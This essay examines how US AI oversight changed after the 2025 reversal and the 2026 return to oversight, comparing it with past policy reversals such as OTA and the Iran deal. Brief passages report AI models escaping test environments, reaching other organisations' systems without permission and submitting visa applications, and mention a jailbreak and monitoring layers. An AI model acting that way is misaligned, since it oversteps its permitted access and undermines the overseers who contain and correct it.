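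Advice to businesses in Colorado fits this pattern. In April 2026 the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* told employers to prepare as though the state's AI law would take effect on 30 June, but to watch for developments that might spare them from complying. Two months later, Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) said that those who had prepared had done so for "the wrong thing". The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the third start date, and a company that ignored the first two saved money. We don't know how many companies did so, and legal advice is a poor guide to what companies spent.

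The effect is weaker where several governments require the same thing. Suppose a federal and a state law each have an independent 50 percent chance of survival, and either alone would impose the full costs in the table. The chance that at least one survives is then 75 percent, and the thorough system is worth building again. This may partly explain why companies kept publishing safety frameworks after Biden's order ended. It is also a drawback of preemption, because a company that answers to only one government has to consider only whether that government will reverse its policy.

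### What supporters of deregulation can claim

Losing a rule is a loss only if the rule was good. According to the December order, 50 sets of state rules are especially hard on start-ups, which can't afford a legal team for each. Supporters of deregulation can also point to Colorado, where legislators failed to agree on substantive amendments in 2025 but reached agreement within two weeks in May 2026, while a federal lawsuit was pending. The new law keeps much of what individuals would notice and drops most of the paperwork. If it proves easier to follow and to defend in court, it may protect more people than a stricter law that never took effect.

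It is plausible that deregulation leaves lasting gains in innovation, but the claim is hard to test. Companies and products started under light rules would mostly survive a return to stricter ones, so the gains could outlast the policy. But AI investment was growing fast before 2025, and the federal duties that Trump removed were too small for their removal to have made much difference. Any large gain must therefore come from avoiding rules that governments would otherwise have added.

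### How deregulation can bring oversight back

Deregulation can also strengthen the demand for rules. On election day in November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Many were presumably worried about electricity bills, water or noise rather than dangerous models, but a candidate can appeal to all of these worries at once. Six months after Trump's order against state AI laws, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing such laws. Each new state law gives companies another reason to keep their compliance staff, and may even lead some companies to support a federal rule, if only to have a single standard.

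Incidents can have the same effect. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said at its launch that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She argued that such an event "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A failure that occurs while the government is promising light rules is easy to blame on those rules, and Houchin's support suggests that this argument can persuade members of the president's own party. The breakout might have happened under Biden's order too, since the order gave nobody the power to stop a test. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of the launch, and Trahan was still revising it in November.

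## Did the US return to oversight in 2026 restore the earlier arrangement?

The US return to oversight in 2026 did not restore the earlier arrangement. The new arrangement is weaker in law than the one Trump cancelled because it does not require companies to report anything, but it has been harsher in practice. Within a month of the new order, officials had cut off public access to one company's models and held back another company's launch. The new arrangement is also more secretive, covers fewer kinds of harm, and is led by intelligence and security officials instead of the Commerce Department. The 2025 reversal probably caused some of these differences, but other explanations fit most of them at least as well.

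### From Mythos to a 30-day window

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The company postponed the public release and gave about 150 leading cyber defenders a preview, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals and foreign governments learned of them.

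The White House drafted an executive order that proposed 90 days of voluntary government access to such models. Trump was due to sign it at a ceremony in May but pulled out a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to the consultancy EY, White House officials and companies had also worried about the draft's effect on innovation. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the access period to 30 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also reported.

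Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does.

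The order gives CAISI, the testing unit at NIST, no role of its own. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Giving CAISI no separate role was a choice, because it had signed testing agreements with three more developers only four weeks earlier. That same week the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for companies to give CAISI any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would have required no new law.

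Most of the order concerns cyber defence more broadly. Agencies must protect their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearing house where companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service did not list the tasks it found similar to those in Biden's order, but the search for software flaws is one candidate, since Biden had the defence and homeland security departments try out AI tools for finding them in government software. Another is hiring, since both presidents ordered agencies to recruit more technical staff. The service noted that the 2026 order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for the clearing house.

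### The testing unit goes quiet

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, the testing unit. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two White House officials with the most influence over CAISI. His letter cited reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

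Budd supported the order and the NSA's part in it. Budd's letter argued on competitive grounds that open results help researchers and companies that build their own tests, and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish.

The halt was probably not total, since the unit later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's report, and issued guidance on measuring uplift in November. But public accounts of how safely American models perform seem to have disappeared. There is a security case for withholding some of this information, since a detailed description of what a model can break into would interest attackers. AISI did publish findings on the cyber abilities of two American models in 2024, but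 those models were far weaker than Mythos. The security case is less convincing for summary scores or for tests unrelated to hacking.

### One model withdrawn and another held back

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, but the whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government apparently acted on a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The government had no formal testing process behind the decision and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

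Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Stratfor's geopolitical analysis *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed this to pressure from the administration. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The delay lasted 12 days.

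### An unpublished framework and a public pledge

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Two days after that deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the framework includes tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the government is inviting developers to take part rather than compelling them.

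As of 13 October, the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This last question matters to the UK because UK AISI can test only what companies agree to provide. If the framework restricts sharing, an American policy could weaken an institute that the British government chose to keep.

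The accord of 29 September is public and two pages long. Trump signed it with leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor does the same. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Banks organise risk control in a similar way.

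The passage about breaking into systems came after Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models in a test environment reached other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, which is also how Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. There is a precedent for that, because Biden's 2023 order built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies (White House, 2024). Biden signed the order less than two months after the last company joined. No federal duty has followed Trump's accord after more than two months.

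### A task force with 120 days

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the newest part of the arrangement. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of these people works for the Commerce Department, which ran most of the 2023 arrangement.

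The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027, so less than half of it had passed by the start of December. At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and other dual uses, and on "model control and accountability". The Force discussed no new laws or rules.

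Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, but did not explain what would happen to a company that reported late. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Some of the oversight may pass to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. An AI version with its own staff and rulebook would be harder to undo than a two-page pledge, because a later president could not abolish it with a signature. It would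 also give companies a large say over their own standards under later governments.

### The two arrangements compared

| | 2023–2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rapid spread of generative AI | Mythos's hacking ability, then models that reached outside their test environments |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act for reports; agreements for testing | No specific statute for the order; agreements for testing; export law for the June controls |
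| Voluntary or mandatory | Reports mandatory, testing voluntary | Access, testing and the accord voluntary; export controls binding |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department, including NIST | Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency; from October also the Super Intelligence Force |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination, privacy and jobs | Cyberattacks in the order; biological and chemical threats and loss of control added in the autumn |
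| Access before release | No fixed period | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Secrecy | Company reports confidential, some test results public | Benchmarks classified, framework unpublished, results for American models mostly withheld |
| Enforcement | Penalties for refusing to report | None in the order, but export controls against one company |

The 2026 order and the accord differ most from the earlier arrangement in the risks they cover. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists social harms among the concerns of Biden's order. Neither the 2026 order nor the accord addresses those harms.

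### Voluntary, or a licence in all but name?

Critics on both the left and the right dispute that the new arrangement is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from a think tank that favours technology and markets, argued on 26 June that the order had in effect created a licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. It cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August, conceding that no single step amounted to licensing but arguing that the steps together did. Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October list of open questions, so those two sources should count as one opinion.

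Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licence or clearance. Lawyers writing in Just Security argued that the order could hardly have imposed mandatory licensing, because that would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. They expected courts to stop any attempt to require licences without such a statute. The Congressional Research Service likewise described the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

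Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A court can strike down an unlawful licensing scheme only if somebody sues, and a company that does what the government asks won't sue. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had also been fighting the Pentagon since February over a plan to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Whatever the order's wording, a request is hard to refuse when it comes from an administration that has recently used its powers this way.

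"Licensing" is a loose description of what happened in June. Fable was already on the market when the Commerce Department acted, so that case was closer to a product recall. Only the GPT-5.6 case looks like approval before release, and one 12-day delay is weak evidence of a system. If a developer released a covered model without asking and suffered no consequences, the arrangement could fairly be called voluntary. A licence would also be more predictable than the current arrangement, because it normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Transformer called the June withdrawal "the worst version" of licensing for roughly this reason. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

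Oversight under Trump is hard to compare with oversight under Biden. Biden's order was mandatory, but it only required paperwork from the few companies it covered and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Companies can legally refuse any request made under Trump's order, but his administration has already taken a product away from its users.

### What each explanation predicts

Trump's present stance explains part of the gap between the earlier arrangement and the 2026 one, and that part has to be set aside before looking for hysteresis. The Commerce Department kept its power to demand reports on training runs but has not used it, because the president does not want it to. The missing reporting duty is therefore not evidence of hysteresis. The missing work on discrimination and privacy isn't either, because nobody has asked the testing unit to rebuild it, though the unit might well struggle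 to do so.

The remaining differences may instead be due to stronger models and new threats, in which case they would exist even if Biden's order had stayed in force. If so, they should mostly concern hacking, where the models changed most, and other governments that face the same models should have made similar changes.

If the gaps are due to lag, they should narrow each year and eventually close, as long as the government's stance holds steady. The parts of the 2024 arrangement that take longest to build should return last.

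If hysteresis explains the gaps in oversight, they should appear where the reversal removed something or let it deteriorate, and they should persist even after officials want it back and have had time to replace it. The strongest evidence would be a case in 2026 where an official tried to use a tool and found that the reversal had removed it.

### Which facts fit

Something similar happened with export law. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that this idea was a strained justification for the June restrictions, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet and so cannot already have been released to anyone. Adding the models themselves to the list of controlled items would have been more direct, but the category for model weights was to come from the Biden-era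 export rule that Trump's officials had decided not to enforce.

Changed conditions explain why officials wanted to restrict Mythos, but not why they had to improvise. If the government had kept the rule, it would have had a list entry ready. But that entry might not have suited the purpose either, because the weights category was meant for copies of a model sent abroad, and Fable's users received only its answers. The argument is also weaker because the department can write a new category at any time. If it does, the gap will have been a delay rather than a lasting effect of dropping the rule.

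It is harder to tell whether the NSA's leading role reflects changed conditions or the lasting effects of the reversal. Hacking is the agency's field, so changed conditions would be a reason to expect it to lead. But CAISI could already run classified tests with other agencies. In the spring of 2026 it lacked money and settled leadership, and an official looking for somewhere to put an urgent programme might have passed over it for that reason alone. The reversal partly caused that weakness, although the small budget dates from 2024.

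The timing of the publication halt counts against hysteresis. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on 1 May 2026, more than 15 months after Trump rescinded Biden's order, so the practice had survived the reversal. Publication stopped in June, as the government was returning to oversight. A lag in restoring the 2024 arrangement cannot explain the halt either, because the halt was a move away from that arrangement. It is better understood as a new loss that came with the return to oversight.

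The best evidence for lag is the widening list of risks. In June the order's tests covered only hacking. By the end of September the accord had added biological and chemical threats and models that do not behave as intended, and in October the Force put the control of models on its agenda and began to plan for incident reports. This looks like a slow return to the safety half of Biden's programme, but changed conditions explain it at least as well, because every step came after an alarming event: Mythos before the order, the escapes from test environments before the accord, and the visa applications at the Force's first meeting. A year without such events would distinguish the two explanations, since the list should keep growing if lag is the cause but stop if changed conditions are.

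The speed of the 2026 effort is evidence against a general loss of capacity. The security agencies finished their framework within the 60-day deadline, and Biden's agencies had also reported finishing their tasks on schedule, including those with 270-day deadlines. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 2025 reversal barely affected the NSA or the Treasury, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of an unpublished framework.

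Some remnants of the earlier arrangement probably made the return easier. After Biden's order, AISI took about ten months to sign its first two testing agreements. In June 2026 the government already had agreements with five developers, experienced testers, and companies that were used to handing over unreleased models. These advantages are also a form of hysteresis, because a government starting from the conditions of early 2023 would have had none of them.

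### Why one swing cannot settle it

The difference between the arrangements of 2024 and 2026 can be written as a sum:

difference = change in stance + changed conditions + unfinished lag + hysteresis

An observer sees only the total of the four parts. One country and one swing give one equation with four unknowns, so a larger estimate for one part can be offset by a smaller estimate for another. Adding the parts together is also a simplification, because they affect each other. For example, the testing unit's small budget mattered more once a model like Mythos had appeared.

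Britain faced the same models in the same months as the United States. If stronger models alone had pushed the United States towards secrecy and the intelligence agencies, Britain would probably have shifted in a similar way, but the public record shows no shift of the same size. UK AISI lost the word "safety" from its name without comparable cuts to its work. It is still the main British tester, and American developers still credit its findings in public. Changed conditions alone therefore do not seem to explain the American unit's weak position.

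Comparing the US with Britain helps separate the effect of the models from the effect of American politics, but not the effect of what Trump did in 2025 from the effect of what he wants now, because Britain had neither a hostile reversal in 2025 nor a president who rejects regulation in 2026. The comparison is also limited because UK AISI never had a reporting duty to lose, and a British minister could not have taken an American company's model off the world market.

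Comparing programs within the US government would hold the president and the models constant. The 2025 reversal spared the TRAINS task force and the national security tests but dropped the consortium and the work on social harms. If a later government funded the spared and dropped programs equally, and the spared ones produced results within months while the dropped ones were still looking for staff years later, the reversal would be the most likely reason. Congress could run a smaller version of this test in 2027 by giving the unit more money. If the problem is only lag, hiring and published evaluations should then recover together within a year or two. If the money arrived and experienced testers still stayed away, hysteresis would be the better explanation.

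Repeated measurements would also help, provided that the government's stance did not change between them. The first could be taken at the Force's deadline in February and repeated each year, recording how many evaluations the unit publishes, which agency decides on a release, and which risks the tests cover. But no measurement taken under Trump can show what would happen if the US government wanted to restore the 2024 arrangement in full. Evidence on that has to come from governments that abandoned a policy, later made a serious effort to return to it, and found out how much of it they could still use.

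## How much came back after earlier policy reversals?

Earlier American reversals had different outcomes. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and another agency took up part of its work 24 years later. The White House dissolved its pandemic directorate in a merger in 2018 and rebuilt it in under three years. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, diplomats tried to restore it and failed. Even if restored, the agreement would no longer have provided the original year of warning before Iran could make the material for a bomb.

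### How often do governments close agencies?

In a 1976 book on whether government organisations are immortal, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared lists of organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15 percent) were gone by 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis gives 62 percent.

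Most of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from their samples. Kaufman's two snapshots miss every body that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, as Glor (2013) objected in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* This omission matters because the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency's creation, according to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004). Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency works, and that they learn mostly from occasional bad news. Many of Kaufman's organisations had passed that age before his count began, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Lewis also included independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside departments.

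Agencies that were only renamed count as survivors in both studies. Kaufman treated an organisation as alive as long as it kept an unbroken boundary around its members. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that rule AISI survived 2025, because it stayed in NIST. But Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, describe Lewis's rule as requiring only a new name and new functions. Under that looser version, AISI's loss of its work on social harms might count as an ending.

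Other researchers define an agency's ending differently, as Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) show in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*. Greasley and Hanretty count a new name as an ending in their study of British agencies. James and colleagues count a change in how an agency is governed, but not a new name. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and counted mergers and splits as endings.

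| Bodies studied | Period | Share that ended | Does a new name alone count as an ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 US organisations that existed in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 15% | No |
| 426 US agencies created from 1946 | 1946–1997 | 59% | No |
| 63 New Deal bodies created from 1933 to 1936 | To 2007 | 75% | No |
| British agencies (Greasley and Hanretty) | 23 years | 58% | Yes |
| 153 British executive agencies (James and colleagues) | 23 years | 71% | No |

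A rate over half a century is a poor guide to the risk in a single year. Lewis's data record 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one calendar year), or just under 4 percent a year. A president from a different party than the one in office at an agency's creation raised the risk by about two-thirds. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. AISI faced a hostile president and had no statutory basis. Even if these disadvantages tripled the average risk, it would have had a nearly 90 percent chance of lasting through the year.

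This weakens the argument that the new name saved the unit, since most agencies survive a hostile president anyway. A study of 142 independent federal agencies by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also weakens it, because it found that changing an agency's core goals had no clear effect on its survival. Neither result is conclusive, because Lewis left out offices too small for the government's official manual, probably including ones like AISI, and the independent agencies in the second study are harder to close than a small unit inside NIST.

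Closures are also an imperfect measure of reversals. Boin and colleagues found that 83 percent of the New Deal bodies that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the party that had created them. Many had presumably done their job or been replaced by something better. The eight that began by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest. This suggests that a testing unit with no statute could be short-lived, although eight is a small sample, and emergency relief programmes that nobody meant to keep may account for part of the gap.

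A count of closed agencies doesn't show whether their work continued. Glor cites a study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Only 314 were outright terminations, while in 1,100 cases one organisation succeeded another. Lewis mentions two closures from 1995 that differed in this respect. When Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, more than 1,200 people lost their jobs and most of its functions ended. Most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as closures, but a later government that wanted the biologists back could have found most of them at the Geological Survey.

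### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its committees advice on science and technology without relying on the White House. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board. By the mid-1990s, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It produced some 750 reports over its lifetime.

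Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and cut off OTA's money the following year, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. The party's leaders presented the closure as a saving, but Carpenter and Lewis note that many Republicans also resented OTA's expansion into subjects such as health care. The National Endowment for the Arts was also a target but survived, and *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) attributes this to its lively network of supporters. OTA mostly served congressional committees, so few people outside Washington would have missed it.

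The closure scattered the staff and ended OTA's practice of assembling panels of outside experts for each long study. The reports survived, and Princeton University put them online. OTA's legal authority also survived, because Congress had stopped the funding without repealing the 1972 law, so reopening the office would have taken only an appropriation. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to reopen it, but the final budget left the money out.

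Part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came back through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO carried out a trial assessment in 2002, on using biometrics at the border, and published others over the following years. In January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with about 50 people, which grew within a few years to more than 100, close to OTA's size. But the team also audits federal science programmes and advises on the cost and management of large projects, so only some of its staff do what OTA did. It answers to the head of GAO, whereas OTA answered to a board of legislators from both parties. GAO also mainly checks existing programmes, while OTA often examined technologies that had no programme yet. GAO's assessments now set out policy options too, which narrows the difference.

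Republicans controlled the House for 20 of the 24 years of delay, and few of them wanted OTA back, so most of the delay is not evidence of hysteresis. The period from 2007 to early 2011 is more telling, because Democrats held both chambers but gave GAO money for technology assessment and left OTA closed. In November 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reopening OTA. GAO's technology assessment team had weakened the case for reopening OTA, which is an effect of the path taken. When Congress wanted technology advice in 1972, GAO had no such team, so Congress built a separate office.

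By 2019 there was also little left of OTA's staff to reassemble. An analyst who was 40 when OTA closed would have been 64. Staff forget what they do not practise, and a gap this long also takes up most of a career, so GAO had to train or recruit nearly everyone. Carpenter and Lewis call it "virtually impossible" to recreate an agency after closing it, but they assume this in their model and do not test it. OTA's history supports a weaker version: Congress could have legally re-established the office at any time, but after a decade or two it would have had little in common with the original.

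### The White House pandemic directorate

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Barack Obama's National Security Council gained a directorate for global health security and biodefence. This small office's job was to notice dangerous outbreaks early and coordinate the many agencies involved.

In May 2018, John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's global health security and biodefence directorate with the staff who dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. The directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left, and no one took over an equivalent post. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, wrote in The Washington Post that Trump had closed it and left the country less prepared. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged office, replied in the same newspaper that the biodefence experts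 had stayed and that the reorganisation had removed duplication. Both accounts can be accurate, because the specialists' work continued but the White House no longer had a senior official responsible solely for pandemics.

The old directorate also left a 69-page playbook for responding to outbreaks, which listed questions for officials to ask at each stage. Politico reported in March 2020 that the administration had not followed it. When an office closes, its documents can remain available with no one responsible for using them.

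Biden restored the directorate by executive order on his first day, in January 2021, 32 months after the merger, and Cameron returned to run it. The recovery was essentially complete. It was quick because the office needed only a few people, and the White House could borrow them from agencies where they had kept working in public health. The pandemic had also removed any doubt that the work was worth doing.

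Congress then tried to make the arrangement last. A spending law of December 2022 created a successor, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, inside the Executive Office of the President. It opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. In January 2025, Trump used the same order to rescind Biden's AI order and the one that had restored the directorate. He could not abolish the successor office by order, because a statute had created it.

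The statute protected the office but not its staffing. According to news reports, it had roughly 20 staff under Biden and almost none by mid-2025. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official and its reported choice to lead the office, resigned that July. The office would still count as a survivor in both Kaufman's study and Lewis's, even though the directorate that Bolton eliminated through a merger in 2018 probably kept more working specialists.

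### The Iran nuclear agreement

The reversal with the most lasting effects concerned a rule rather than an office. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. The agreement of July 2015 limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, keeping 300 kilograms of the product in gas form, and using about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge for enrichment. These limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months, so that other governments would have that year to respond.

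Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year, then broke them in steps. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. It also built and ran much better centrifuges. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in about 12 days.

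Much of this was reversible. Iran could have shipped the extra uranium abroad, as it did with about 11 tonnes in 2015, and dismantled the new machines. But its engineers would still have known how to build and run them. A simplified example, with invented figures for the new machines, shows how that knowledge shortens the warning time. Suppose a weapon's worth of material takes 5,000 units of enrichment work and the permitted machines do 5,000 units a year, so the warning time is 12 months. Now suppose the engineers can secretly make 1,000 better machines, each doing five units a year, and start them three months after Iran decides to break the agreement. The old machines do 1,250 units in those three months. The old and new machines together then do 10,000 units a year and finish the remaining 3,750 in four and a half months. The warning time has fallen to seven and a half months, although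 the agreement permits exactly what it did before.

A tougher agreement could restore the one-year breakout time, but in this example negotiators would have to cut the permitted capacity by three-quarters, from 5,000 units a year to 1,250, and Iran would presumably want something in return. In February 2022, during talks on reviving the agreement, The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials expected a restored agreement to leave a breakout time of significantly less than a year. The talks failed later that year. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned that September.

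Iran would have gained some of the knowledge anyway. The agreement allowed limited research on advanced centrifuges, and several of its limits were due to loosen after eight to ten years. The withdrawal therefore brought forward part of a loss that the negotiators had already accepted. However, if the United States had returned in early 2019, almost everything would still have been in place.

The gap in the monitoring record, by contrast, is permanent. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors the additional access that the agreement required, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later said it had lost track of how many centrifuge parts Iran had made. Inspectors who return can count the machines they are shown, but they cannot record what workshops made while they lacked access, so every later estimate of warning time is less certain.

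### What carries over to AI testing

OTA's closure is most relevant to the work that AISI lost outright, on social harms and with its consortium. Legal authority and an archive were not enough to bring OTA back, and they would not be enough here. The larger warning is that a substitute can weaken the case for rebuilding. The NSA now leads the classified tests of models' hacking ability, and if it does this well, Congress may see less reason to rebuild a civilian unit that tests for more kinds of harm and publishes the results. OTA is a poor guide to how fast any loss would happen, because its reports on slow-moving subjects stayed useful for years, while a test result describes one model and soon loses most of its value. OTA also did not depend on companies to hand over unreleased products.

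The pandemic directorate is probably the closest match for the testing unit as a whole. Both were small, were created by executive action, and lost their status as separate units more than they lost staff. The gap was also short in each case. About 16 months passed between Trump's rescission of Biden's AI order and the order of June 2026. If the three senior officials the White House plans to move keep working on tests, a future commerce secretary could bring them back as easily as Biden brought back Cameron.

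The comparison fails in one respect, because AI testers have fewer places to practise in the meantime. Public health specialists had large agencies to return to, and a coordinating office can start work with a few experienced people and their contacts. Testers need secure computers and access to unreleased models, and outside the companies only a few places, such as UK AISI and the NSA, offer anything similar. If the American unit shrank, many of its people would probably go to developers that pay far more.

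The successor office also shows that the bills to write the AI testing unit into law would not ensure that its posts are filled. A statute would stop a president from abolishing the unit by decree, and Lewis's figures suggest that this protection is worth having. But H.R. 9363 sets a maximum for hiring, not the minimum that the pandemic office needed.

AI companies' growing skill appears similar to Iran's progress with centrifuges, but it is a changed condition rather than hysteresis. Biden's order never restricted training, so companies would have learned the same techniques if it had stayed in force. Iran, by contrast, gained its experience by doing what the agreement had forbidden. The effect on a restored policy could still be similar. If companies have learned since 2023 to get the same abilities from less computation, the order's reporting threshold would now give the government less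 warning, just as the old limits on centrifuges would have. AI developers also have reasons to cooperate that Iran did not, because they want to sell to the public and to the government.

Iran's monitoring gap is a closer parallel to AI. Because the federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, officials have no complete record of what developers have trained since then or how they guarded it. Unlike Iran's workshops, the companies' computers keep logs, which a later government could ask for. It could also test an old model if the developer had kept the weights. But it could recover only what the companies had chosen to save while nobody required them to.

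## How can a model give governance a memory?

A model gives governance a memory if it tracks something that a change of stance cannot reset at once, such as an office's capacity, the set of existing institutions, or which agency holds a task. The effect of a swing back depends on which of these the model tracks. If capacity fades and recovers, governance only lags behind the change in stance. If governments need more concern to create an institution than to keep it, some institutions survive a reversal, and a full swing back restores the rest. If a rival agency can take over the work in the meantime, the earlier arrangement may never return.

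Unless a source is named, the numbers in these models illustrate how each model works and are not estimates for any real agency.

### Why one variable is not enough

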